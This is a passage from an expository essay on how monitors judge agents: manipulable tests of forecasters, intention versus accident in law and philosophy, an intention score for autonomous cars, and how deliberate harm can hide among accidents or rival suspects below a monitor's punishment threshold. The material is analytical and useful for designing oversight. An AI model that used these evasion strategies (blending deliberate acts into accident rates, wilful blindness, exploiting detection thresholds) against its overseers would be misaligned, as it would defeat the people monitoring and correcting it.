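
Under these conditions, for any $\delta>0$, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every possible sequence of outcomes. If true experts pass 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can bring their own chance of passing as close to 95% as they like, however much data the tester collects.

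The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather. By the first condition, a forecaster who knew the opponent's odds could pass the test with probability $1-\varepsilon$ by reporting them. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single random strategy does almost as well against every opponent. The theorem applies because of the second condition.

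This proof shows that a strategy exists but may not provide a usable one. Foster and Hart make the same point about minimax proofs of calibration. Finding the strategy may sometimes be too hard in practice, and Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. They also show that no single strategy can pass every test of this kind, so the forecaster needs to know something about which test it will face.

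A tester could give up the first condition. Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. In their example, the informative forecaster scores 0 and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. But the best possible score depends on how predictable the events are. Someone who knows a coin is fair also scores 0.25 when forecasting its tosses, so a pass mark of 0.1 would reject a true expert.

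### Complete theories and rival experts

A tester can get around the theorem by dropping the second condition and demanding a complete theory in advance, with a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that uses such theories. In simplified form, the tester starts with a fixed list of outcome sequences. For each sequence, the tester finds a point where the theory gives almost no chance that the outcomes will match the sequence up to that point and depart from it later. If they do, the tester rejects the theory. The tester can choose these points so that the chances add up to as little as necessary, which makes a true theory very unlikely to be rejected. But the list is the same for every theory, and however an ignorant forecaster randomises, there are outcomes that would lead the tester to reject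 nearly all the theories the forecaster might have drawn.

To calculate those chances, the tester needs forecasts for days that have not happened, so the theory has to be complete. Many experts could not supply a complete theory. For example, a weather forecaster may not know tomorrow's chance of rain until she has today's measurements.

The guarantee also establishes only that some outcomes would expose the forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni explicitly do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that, even against a test like this one, an ignorant forecaster can put off rejection for any number of periods chosen in advance, such as the 30 years until they expect to retire.

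Comparing several experts avoids the need for complete theories. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, which checks each expert's forecasts separately for every combination of forecasts the experts give. Suppose that in many months one expert puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one expert will fail the test. If it rises in 35% of those months, both experts will fail, provided the test is precise enough to distinguish these figures.

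A true expert is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, any strategy that a false expert uses will fail for all but a small set of the processes that could be generating the outcomes. ("Small" is used in a topological sense, which does not imply that the exceptions are improbable.) The experts have to announce each forecast at the same time, so a false expert cannot copy the true expert's forecast.

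The test has much less power without a true expert, because false experts who always agree with each other face only the ordinary calibration test. Feinberg and Stewart show that a stricter version almost always prevents two false experts from both passing, but it also fails some true ones. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed comparing experts by how probable their forecasts made the actual outcomes. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), they showed that if one expert knows the process and the other does not, either the test identifies the informed expert or the two sets of forecasts are close. If the forecasts are close, it may not matter much to the tester which expert to believe.

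### Restricting what the expert may claim

A tester who already knows something about the world can refuse to consider some theories. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is the same every day and is one of 100 known values, and the forecaster has to name the right one. A true expert can do this, and a long enough record will confirm the answer. An ignorant forecaster has to guess, and however they choose, there is at least one value they have no more than a 1% chance of naming. If that value is the true one, they will almost certainly fail.

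This works because the forecaster cannot answer "I don't know". If the rules also allowed the theory that all 100 values are equally likely, the test would have to pass people who said so when it was true, and an ignorant forecaster could give that answer and usually pass. Pomatto's general condition follows the same logic. Someone unsure which permitted theory is true can forecast a weighted average of them. The tester can screen out ignorant forecasters if and only if some such average is far enough from every permitted theory in total variation distance.

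A tester who does this will also reject any true expert whose theory is not on the list. The tester may also have little need for an expert. Olszewski and Sandroni note that a tester who knew that the daily chance never changed could work it out from the data. But in another of their examples, the tester permits every theory except those close to one particular theory. The data alone would not reveal the true process, and an ignorant forecaster still cannot be sure of passing.

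These results all assume that an expert already knows the right probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023, revised December 2026) instead treats expertise as the ability to find out more. Under their contract, the expert receives a fixed sum, names the least likely outcome, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. In an invented example, the sum is £450, the penalty is £1,000, and a medical trial will either succeed or fail. Someone who thinks the two equally likely and can't find out more expects to lose £500 in penalties and should refuse. An expert with the same opinion who can run a pilot study for £25 might cut the risk of the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and would then gain £50 on average.

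An overconfident charlatan will still accept, because one who wrongly puts the chance of success at only 25% expects to lose just £250 in penalties. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that charlatans with certain beliefs will accept any contract that is acceptable to every expert. Their contract also requires an upper limit on the cost of useful information and a penalty large enough to make getting that information worthwhile.

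### Making falsification costly

So far, the agent has been able to imitate success with almost no effort or expense. In many real tests, imitation takes some effort or money, as when a car maker fits a device that lowers emissions only under test conditions or a bank hides bad assets before an inspection. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) ask what test a decision maker should use when agents know the test and can falsify its inputs, but only with effort or expense.

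In an invented example, cars are either clean or dirty, approval is worth £1,000 per car to the manufacturer, and making a dirty car look clean costs £200. If nobody can see the falsification, cheating pays whenever it raises the chance of approval by more than 20 percentage points. To remove the temptation, a test that approves every clean car must also approve at least 80% of dirty ones. If cheating cost £1,000 or more, the test could approve every clean car and reject every dirty one. Skreta and Perez-Richet show that when there are only two types, the decision maker cannot do better by letting some agents cheat. With a continuous range of types, the best test for the decision maker can be one under which agents cheat, possibly at great expense to themselves.

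The decision maker can do better if they can see how much falsification there is, for example because too many cars get top marks. Falsification then makes good grades less convincing, so the manufacturer gains less from it. In the two-type case, the best test has one failing grade and a range of passing grades that give stronger or weaker evidence of a clean car. The more dirty cars the manufacturer passes off as clean, the more of the passing grades become too weak to win approval. Skreta and Perez-Richet set the grades so that this loss exactly cancels the gain from cheating. The decision maker then gets at least half the benefit of knowing every car's true type, even if falsification costs the manufacturer nothing.

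## Accident, negligence and intention

When a mimic's fund crashes, its investors know that something went wrong and who was in charge, but they may not know whether the manager deliberately gambled with their money or sincerely believed that the market would not fall. The same doubt can arise about any visible harm, and there are possible answers besides "on purpose" and "by accident".

### Four levels of fault

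The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for US criminal law, has four levels of fault. Suppose an office worker wipes a computer drive, destroying the only copy of a spreadsheet that auditors want to see. The worker's fault could be at any of the four levels.

| Level | What it requires | The worker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the agent's conscious object | Wipes the drive to keep the spreadsheet from the auditors |
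| Knowledge | The agent is practically certain of the result | Wipes the drive to sell the computer, knowing that the spreadsheet is on it |
| Recklessness | The agent is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Thinks the drive may well hold audit files and wipes it anyway |
| Negligence | The agent is unaware of such a risk, but a reasonable person would notice it | Never thinks of audit files, though the label on the drive reads "Accounts" |

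The worker may also be blameless, for instance if a colleague had just moved the spreadsheet onto a drive labeled "Empty". In all five cases the auditors find a blank drive.

Parameswaran (2021), in *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*, points out that recklessness and negligence involve the same degree of risk and differ only in whether the particular worker noticed it. This difference can determine whether there was a crime, because the Code requires at least recklessness for most crimes. The worker need not have known that the act was illegal, but must have been aware of the relevant facts. In Parameswaran's example, someone who walks out of a restaurant with another customer's umbrella may have thought it was their own.

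Purpose is not just a higher degree of certainty than knowledge. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) allows an agent to intend an unlikely result, since otherwise people could attempt long-shot crimes without blame. A worker who wipes one of twenty drives in the hope that it holds the spreadsheet acts with purpose, though the chance of success is 5%.

Wilful blindness is harder to classify. Suppose the worker suspects that the spreadsheet is on the drive and avoids looking so they can later say they didn't know. A rule that punishes only knowledge rewards this. Courts that apply the doctrine of wilful blindness treat such people as if they had known. The doctrine is controversial, and courts differ in how far they accept it. A monitor can at least consider how easy it would have been to look and whether the worker usually does. If the worker opens nearly every other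 drive before wiping it, not opening this one is suspicious.

Self-deception leaves even less evidence than wilful blindness, because the worker no longer has a suspicion to hide. A worker who badly wants the drive to be empty may come to believe that it is, and would then sincerely deny knowing of the risk. On a strict reading, that rules out recklessness and leaves negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. The monitor might check whether the worker needs less evidence to believe convenient things than inconvenient ones, but it would have to examine more than one belief.

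### What the agent would have done

Philosophers have tried to distinguish results that someone intends from those they merely expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word that Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. One can apply without the others. For example, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned, but keeps pumping because he wants his pay. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires to harm them. Under the Model Penal Code, he would be acting with knowledge but without purpose.

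Michael Bratman's two pilots, described in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, illustrate the same difference. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill children and terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. In the usual version, the plant is next to the school, and Strategic Bomber knows the explosion will kill the same children.

We can tell the pilots apart by asking what each would do if the effect were blocked. If the enemy had evacuated the school, Strategic Bomber would still bomb the plant, but Terror Bomber would have no reason to bomb the school. We can also ask what each would do if something else would cause the same effect. If the children were certain to die in another attack, Terror Bomber could stay at home, but Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the plant.

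*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turned the second question into mathematics, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined it. Let $Y$ be a set of outcomes of the agent's act $a$. The agent intended them if there is an alternative act $a'$ for which

$$E[U\mid a]\;\le\;E[U\mid a',\ Y\text{ fixed as it would be under }a]$$

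and no smaller set of outcomes would do. Here $E[U]$ is the agent's expected utility, a measure of how good the agent expects things to be by its own lights.

Suppose that losing the spreadsheet is worth 10 to the worker, having an empty drive is worth 2, and the effort and risk of wiping the drive subtract 5. Wiping it is then worth 7, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the spreadsheet were going to vanish anyway, leaving the drive alone would be worth 10, so the worker would not wipe it. The worker therefore intended to destroy the spreadsheet. If the drive were going to be empty anyway but the spreadsheet survived elsewhere, leaving the drive alone would be worth only 2, so the worker would still wipe it, which makes the empty drive a welcome side effect.

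The smallest set can contain several outcomes. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends the payment and not the loss of the car. Many people will think this is too lenient, and Ashton's requirements for a legal definition include a second category, indirect intent, for near-certain side effects. For example, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to murder the passengers.

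One outcome rarely answers these questions, because they concern situations that did not occur. Imagine a tidy worker who only wants an empty drive and a guilty one who wants to destroy evidence. If both would certainly have wiped the drive, the wiped drive does not help distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is 1). Now suppose both had known that the auditors already had a copy, and that 90% of tidy workers and 10% of guilty ones would still have wiped it. A wipe would then be nine times as probable from a tidy worker. But the auditors have only one drive, wiped once, so they cannot observe what the worker would have done knowing about a copy.

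Even an outcome that the agent wanted can be an accident. Ward and colleagues retell a story about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. A detective could establish that Louis planned to kill his uncle, had a motive and caused his death, but Louis did not kill him intentionally.

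The counterfactual questions can also be ambiguous. Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, objects that the story of the pilots does not specify what they believe. If both think that killing children would help win the war, it is unclear why only one of them sets out to do it. If only Terror Bomber thinks so, Strategic Bomber might also have set out to kill children if he had shared that belief. A monitor using the test has to decide what to hold fixed. Changing the situation may also change how the agent understands it, as Ward and colleagues found when they tried the test on the language model GPT-4.

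An agent's later behaviour may help show whether it intended the harm. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2018) discusses another Alice, who worries that because she wants an immoral chief executive dead, she intends the death that her act will cause. Pruss argues that she does not intend it if she would aim elsewhere or call an ambulance if she could, even if only duty moves her and she would rejoice at the death. Similarly, a worker who rushes to recover the deleted spreadsheet before anyone asks for it has given some evidence of innocence, though a worker who expects an investigation could do the same for show.

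### A score for intention

With a machine, investigators can sometimes work out what it would have done. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a score for cases where they have the machine's decision rule and a model of its surroundings. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. From this, software calculates the probability that the agent will reach a particular result, and the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted decision rule could achieve. The *intention quotient* is

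$$\rho=\frac{P_{\text{agent}}-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

The ratio is 1 if the agent does everything possible to bring about the result and 0 if it does everything possible to avoid it. The denominator, called the *scope of agency*, is how much difference the agent's choices could make.

Suppose an agent could make the probability of a collision as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and its actual conduct makes it 0.85. The scope of agency is 0.8, and the quotient is (0.85 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 0.94. If the range had been 0.8 to 0.9 instead, the same 0.85 would give a quotient of 0.5 and a scope of only 0.1, because the agent's conduct would have had little effect on the probability of a collision.

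The formula requires the agent's true probability, and a monitor who has to estimate it from results may be far off. If an agent reached the result in 17 of 20 independent trials, its observed rate is 0.85, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.62 to 0.97. Across that interval, the quotient ranges from 0.65 to 1.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. They required a scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict, and took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The quotient averaged 0.73 over the moments before the crash, with more weight on moments when the car could make more difference. But the scope was only 0.18, because by then little could have prevented the collision. So they varied the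 slipperiness, the view and the pedestrian's caution, and calculated how the car would behave in each new version.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes the designs of three cars used in a comparison. The first was programmed to hit a pedestrian if it could, the second ignored the pedestrian, and the third drove cautiously.

| Car | Scenarios examined | Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
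|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.64 | 0.53 | None |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

The scores match the cars' designs, and Cano Córdoba suggests that a mid-range quotient may indicate recklessness or negligence. But the demonstration used only three hand-made cars, and the thesis calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary.

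The quotient measures how effectively an agent brings about a result, whether as a goal or as a side effect. Suppose Bob's available actions gave Alice's car between a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, and burning the garage gave it a 0.85 chance. His quotient for destroying the car is 0.94, the same as for an arsonist who wanted the car destroyed.

The method lets investigators exclude some alternatives from the comparison. If they consider only ways of burning the garage, and these would all destroy the car with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the scope falls to 0.1 and the method gives no verdict. If Bob could have burned the garage just as easily after warning Alice to move her car, the scope is wide again and his quotient is high. That is reasonable evidence that he did not care about the car, but it does not show that he wanted to destroy it.

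To find that out, investigators could repeat the calculation with the car parked in another street. Bob would still burn the garage, so his quotient for the car would drop to about 0, while the arsonist would go after the car and his quotient would stay high. Averaging over the two locations, with equal scope in each, would give Bob about 0.47, close to the score of the reckless car. Adding more scenarios with the car out of reach of the fire would lower his average further. The result therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the investigators choose.

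### Why motive might matter

The main practical reason to establish motive is that it helps predict what the agent will do next. A careless worker may wipe any drive at any time, and automatic backups would prevent most of the harm. A worker who wanted the spreadsheet gone may behave perfectly until there is something else to hide, and will then delete the backup too. In general, an agent that intends a result will look for another route if the first is blocked, so a safeguard that fully prevents careless harm can be only a minor obstacle to a determined wrongdoer.

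Teichman (2017), in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, reviews theories of punishment that use motive in different ways. Rehabilitation aims to change an offender's values and beliefs, so it matters which ones led to the offence. Incapacitation aims to remove the risk of further offences, so it depends on how large that risk is. Retributivists think that an intentional killer deserves more punishment than a reckless one, even if neither will kill again.

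One can object that predicting an agent's behaviour does not require attributing mental states to it. The monitor needs a good account of how the agent behaves in different situations, and "motive" may be no more than a convenient label for that. Ward and colleagues prove something close to this for an idealised agent, which always makes the best choice after any change to its surroundings and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Its intentions, as they define them, can be inferred from how its behaviour changes, without knowing its goals. The harm is also the same whatever the worker was thinking, since the auditors have lost their spreadsheet either way.

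Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose faulty camera reads speed limits of 30 as 80. It drives at 80 km/h in 30 km/h zones, just like a car designed to speed there. The two cars are equally dangerous to other road users, and Cano Córdoba defends the intention quotient on that basis, even though it would score the camera fault as intentional speeding.

But the cars are equivalent only while they rely on those signs. If both received speed limits from a digital map, the faulty car would slow down to 30 and the other might not. A new camera would also fix only the faulty car. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the monitor can observe. A monitor who could test the agent in every situation that matters would not need to know its motive to predict its behaviour, but one who has seen only a few situations has to extrapolate, and could do so from a hypothesis about what the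 agent wants. The retributivist's interest in motive does not depend on prediction, so better testing would not remove it.

### Acting without settling the question

A monitor can put off judging motive when the same response is best whatever the motive was. The tax authority can collect missing tax from forgetful and dishonest taxpayers alike. The worker's employer can restore the files, add backups the worker cannot delete, and require a second person's approval before anyone wipes a drive. These measures take up some of an innocent worker's time. Dismissal would harm an innocent worker much more, so it needs better evidence.

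Punishment is harder, especially if the monitor meets the agent only once, as with Rubinstein's taxpayer. The law can make it easier by changing what the prosecution has to prove. *Intention in Action*, a chapter on criminal law, notes that in English law someone who intentionally damages another person's property is guilty of criminal damage, whereas theft also requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property permanently. A court can convict for criminal damage without asking what the offender hoped to achieve.

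*Strict liability* goes further and punishes agents for the outcome regardless of what they knew or intended. It is easy to apply and makes wilful blindness pointless, but it also punishes people who took every reasonable care. The Model Penal Code allows it only for minor offences that carry no penalty worse than a fine.

Parameswaran compares strict liability with a recklessness standard in an economic model. Suppose that wiping an old drive benefits the worker and society by £100 if nobody needs its contents, and costs society £900 if someone does. Wiping is then worthwhile if the chance that someone needs the contents is below 10%. Under strict liability, a worker who puts this chance at $p$ and the chance of detection at $\varphi$ expects to lose $p\varphi F$, where $F$ is the fine. If the fine is £4,000, workers who think detection has a 25% chance will wipe drives up to the correct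 10% threshold. But workers who think detection is certain will refuse to wipe any drive with more than a 2.5% chance of holding something important, so they will leave useful work undone. A fine of £1,000 would give these workers the correct threshold but would be too low for the first group.

A recklessness standard solves this by punishing only workers who believed that the risk was at least 10%. With the £4,000 fine, both groups stop at 10%, because they aren't punished below that level and the fine outweighs the benefit above it. Parameswaran finds that when workers can choose whether to investigate the risk, the standard works well only if courts also punish wilful blindness.

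The basic model's weakness here is that it assumes the court learns exactly what the agent believed, which a monitor who sees only the outcome cannot do. Parameswaran also finds that strict liability can be better when punishment itself benefits society, for instance because fines replace harmful taxes. That may help explain why strict liability usually carries fines rather than prison.

Under a *negligence standard*, an agent is at fault if they did not take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The monitor can often check this from conduct, such as whether the worker read the label on the drive. Careful people who have accidents escape punishment, but people who are incapable of ordinary care do not. A deliberate wrongdoer who takes all the usual precautions may also escape punishment.

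A third approach is to grade penalties by the strength of the evidence. The earlier tax example, in which 100 of the 480 taxpayers with omissions were dishonest and a second set of accounts gave away half of the dishonest and almost none of the honest, allows a rough comparison. Suppose also that 80% of the dishonest and 30% of the honest kept careless records. The table sets the fines so that a dishonest taxpayer with an omission always pays £1,000 on average. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the signals are independent given honesty or dishonesty.)

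| Rule | Fine | Average paid by an honest taxpayer with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £1,000 for any omission | £1,000 |
| Negligence | £1,250 for an omission with careless records | £375 |
| Proof of dishonesty | £2,000 for an omission with a second set of accounts | £2 |
| Graded | £1,600 with a second set of accounts, £400 without | about £401 |

Requiring proof of dishonesty is by far the best rule for honest taxpayers. But it means investigating all 480 taxpayers, and the fine has to be £2,000 because half of the dishonest pay nothing. If the law capped fines at £1,600, the dishonest would pay only £800 on average. The graded rule makes up the difference by fining people against whom there is little evidence, most of whom are honest.

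Grading can also be done without hurting the innocent. Siegel and Strulovici (2019), in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, start from a court with a single guilty verdict and the best single sentence for it. They prove that the court can always do better by dividing convictions into two classes and shortening the sentence for the class with weaker evidence, without raising anyone's chance of conviction or lengthening anyone's sentence.

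An invented example shows why. Suppose 95 of 100 convicts are guilty and 5 are innocent, and all get the same sentence. If that is the best single sentence, the benefit of cutting a day for the 5 innocent convicts must equal the loss, in deterrence and deserved punishment, from cutting a day for the 95 guilty ones. The benefit of a day less for one innocent convict therefore equals the loss from a day less for 19 guilty ones. Now suppose the half with weaker evidence against them contains 46 guilty convicts and 4 innocent ones. If the loss from one guilty convict counts as 1, cutting a day for this half gains 4 times 19, or 76, and loses 46.

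Critics of graded sentences worry that the state could imprison people whose guilt is less than certain. Siegel and Strulovici's scheme avoids this by leaving acquittals unchanged. Another worry is that courts and lawyers would search less hard for evidence if a partly proved case could still bring some punishment, but Siegel and Strulovici show that an intermediate verdict can make further evidence more valuable. Their model leaves out plea bargaining, which decides many cases in the United States.

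They also consider dividing acquittals into two verdicts. Scottish courts could at the time return "not guilty" or "not proven". Neither led to punishment, but "not proven" implied that the defendant was more likely to be guilty. This distinction gives the public more information but stigmatizes innocent defendants whose cases happened to look suspicious.

Teichman argues that criminal law already implicitly grades penalties by how certain guilt is. When prosecutors cannot prove the full offence, they can often prove a lesser one that needs less evidence and carries a smaller penalty. He counts rules about states of mind as part of this grading. On that view, the levels of fault reflect both how much the court was able to find out and how much the offender was to blame.

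### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is the advice never to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. It is often sound as a claim about prior probabilities. Suppose a large firm's workers destroy 200 files by mistake each year and 2 deliberately. If a monitor knows only that a file was destroyed, the odds are 100 to 1 against malice.

Asking whether stupidity "adequately explains" a loss is too weak a test, because stupidity can explain the loss of any file, including losses that are much more probable under malice. Suppose that 1 in 500 mistaken deletions destroys a file that auditors have just requested, compared with 1 in 2 deliberate ones. The likelihood ratio is 250, which raises prior odds of 1 to 100 to 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice, a probability of about 71%. The deletion could still have been a mistake, but saying only that ignores most of the evidence.

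The razor also offers only two explanations, malice and stupidity. Neither fits the worker who deliberately avoided looking at the drive or the man who kept pumping poisoned water for his wages. Someone who acted without malice may still have acted knowingly or recklessly, and the Model Penal Code treats both as serious fault.

Even a low probability of malice can justify some action. A 1% chance that a worker is destroying evidence is far too low to justify dismissing them, but it may be enough to justify copying the remaining files that night.

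The monitor's own policy can also change the prior. If workers learn that the firm attributes every lost file to carelessness, deliberate deletion becomes safer for them. If deliberate deletions rose from 2 a year to 50 while mistakes stayed at 200, one lost file in five would be deliberate, but the firm would still record every loss as carelessness.

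## Hiding behind accidents

A firm that puts every lost file down to carelessness makes it safer for workers to destroy files on purpose. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accidents of some kind happen at a known rate.
2. The monitor punishes an agent only when guilt is likely enough.
3. The agent knows both of these facts.
4. So agents can deliberately cause some harm that looks accidental and go unpunished, and the more accidents there are, the more harm they can cause.

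If nothing distinguishes the deliberate cases, the limit is easy to work out. With $a$ accidents and $d$ deliberate acts a year, the probability that any one case was deliberate is $d/(a+d)$. A monitor who punishes only above a probability $t$ will punish nobody as long as

$$d\le\frac{t}{1-t}\,a$$

Suppose a firm loses 200 files a year by accident. If it dismisses workers only when their guilt is more likely than not, workers can deliberately destroy another 200 without being dismissed. That limit rises to 2,000 if the firm follows Blackstone and demands odds of 10 to 1. Twice as many accidents would double either limit. The firm would notice losing 2,200 files instead of 200, but it still could not identify any worker whose guilt met its standard.

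The accident rate in this formula should include only accidents that the monitor can't distinguish from the deliberate act. In the earlier example, only 1 mistaken deletion in 500, or 0.4 a year, destroyed a file that auditors had just requested. Even at odds of 10 to 1, the workers could destroy only 4 requested files a year. Accidents therefore do much less to hide the destruction of the files that a guilty worker most wants gone. But agents can sometimes make their deliberate acts easier to pass off as accidents. An office that never labels its drives will lose more files by accident, and a monitor who doesn't know the true accident rate may accept an inflated one.

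The premise about punishment fits criminal courts best. Under strict liability, a person can't escape liability just because the harm looks like an accident, and an insurer can raise a customer's premium after any claim.

That leaves the question of whether people actually notice that they have cover and use it.

### Experiments with an excuse

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In each pair of students, one, the divider, split $20 between the two of them. Sometimes chance set the split instead. In one version, chance gave the partner either $1 or $19, with equal probability. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the divider was and how much the partner got, but not whether the divider or chance had decided the amount.

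Each divider made choices for four games, with a 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% probability that chance would intervene. The table shows what the 29 dividers in this version gave when the decision was theirs.

| Amount given to the partner | Chance never intervenes | Chance intervenes 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10, an equal split | 69% | 34% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Nothing | 17% | 10% |

When chance never intervened, a $1 gift was certainly the divider's choice. With a 75% probability of intervention, chance produced a $1 gift in 37.5% of games and dividers chose to give $1 in about 12% of games. An observer who saw a $1 gift should then have thought it only about 24% likely that the divider had chosen it.

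Giving $1 is strong evidence that the dividers wanted their choice to look like chance, because a purely greedy divider would give nothing. In another version, where chance gave the partner $0 or $20, selfish dividers gave nothing instead, never $1.

Andreoni and Bernheim also prove, in a model of people who care about both fairness and looking fair, that people hide more when chance is more likely to decide the outcome. In the experiment, hiding increased significantly when the probability of intervention rose from 0% to 25% and from 25% to 50%, but not from 50% to 75%. About a third of dividers still split the money equally at 75%, so many people don't hide even when they can. The only penalty was other people's opinion, so the results may not hold for people who face prison.

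*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) gave people a different excuse, not knowing how their choice would affect someone else. In the ordinary version of the game, each of 19 dividers chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a partner, or $5 for each. Fourteen (74%) chose the equal split.

In the hidden-information version, the divider still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but the partner's payments might have been swapped. If they had been, the $6 option gave the partner $5 and was better for both. Dividers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of 32 (44%) did not. In the 16 games where the $6 option hurt the partner, only 6 dividers (about 37%) chose the fair option.

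Not clicking is a small-scale form of wilful blindness. Unlike Andreoni and Bernheim's dividers, someone who doesn't click can also avoid admitting to themselves that they chose to be selfish. In a third version, which was closer to an accident, a computer could cut in at any moment during the first ten seconds and choose at random, and the partner never learned whether the divider or the computer had chosen. Of the 22 dividers who chose before the computer did, 12 took the selfish option.

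These groups were small, but the result about ignorance has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, where not even the experimenters could link choices to people. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis, pooled 56 comparisons covering more than 6,500 participants. About 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. An excuse does not always make people less altruistic, though. Van der Weele et al. (2014) reported that people in trust games returned favours about as often with an excuse not to as without one.

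An older experiment used a choice that looks less like a test of generosity. In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), Melvin Snyder and colleagues asked participants to choose one of two places to watch a film. A person wearing a leg brace sat in one, and a person without a visible disability sat in the other. When both places showed the same film, 58% of participants sat with the disabled person, compared with 17% when the films were different. A second experiment in the article found the same pattern.

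No one's choice in the second group was suspicious by itself, since anyone may prefer one film to another. The avoidance appears only when the two groups are compared. A monitor who can vary whether an excuse is available, or find cases where its availability happened to vary, may therefore be able to measure how much misconduct the excuse hides without identifying who was responsible.

### Hiding among suspects

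In another version of Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, two dividers decided together, and either could block the selfish split. Even so, 13 of 20 dividers chose it. Each could partly blame the other, and agents can do the same whenever several of them might have caused a harm.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem with cyberattacks in mind. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American computer systems. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the attackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country leaving a false trail.

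In the model, several possible attackers each decide whether to attack a defender, who wants to retaliate but only against the guilty. The defender then sees a signal, which may point to the right attacker or the wrong one, miss an attack, or indicate an attack that never happened.

Suppose there are two suspects, North and South, and each attacks at 10% of its opportunities. The numbers here and in the next few paragraphs are invented. If the evidence from an attack fits both equally well, each is 50% likely to be guilty. If South starts attacking at 30% of its opportunities, the probability that North was behind any given attack falls to 25%. A defender who retaliates only against suspects who are at least 40% likely to be guilty will then leave North alone. North can attack without facing retaliation, so it will attack more often, which in turn reduces the suspicion on South. North's rate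 stops rising at 20%, because North is then 40% likely to be guilty and faces retaliation again. Baliga and colleagues use the term "strategic complementarity" for the way one attacker's aggression encourages the others.

Accidents have the same effect as a suspect who can't be deterred. The more often they happen, the less likely it is that North or South is responsible for any given incident, so both can hide wrongdoing more easily. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence.

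Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify. Suppose a defender retaliates only when it is at least 80% sure who attacked. Its current system detects 50 of every 100 attacks and points to the right suspect in 45 of them, or 90%, so the defender retaliates every time. A new system then detects another 40 attacks but points to the right suspect in only 24 of them, or 60%. If the defender can't tell which system a report came from, the evidence is now right in 69 of 90 cases, or about 77%. That is below the threshold, so the defender stops retaliating and the attackers are no longer deterred. A defender who could tell the reports apart would ignore the new ones and keep retaliating on the old ones, so deterrence would not weaken.

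Seeking too much certainty can also let more attackers escape. Suppose a defender faces 100 attacks, with evidence that is 85% reliable. If it retaliates every time, it punishes the real attacker in 85 cases. More thorough analysis then proves who was responsible in 40 cases, but the evidence in the other 60 is only 75% reliable. If the defender now retaliates only in the 40 proven cases, it never punishes an innocent country, but 60 attackers escape instead of 15.

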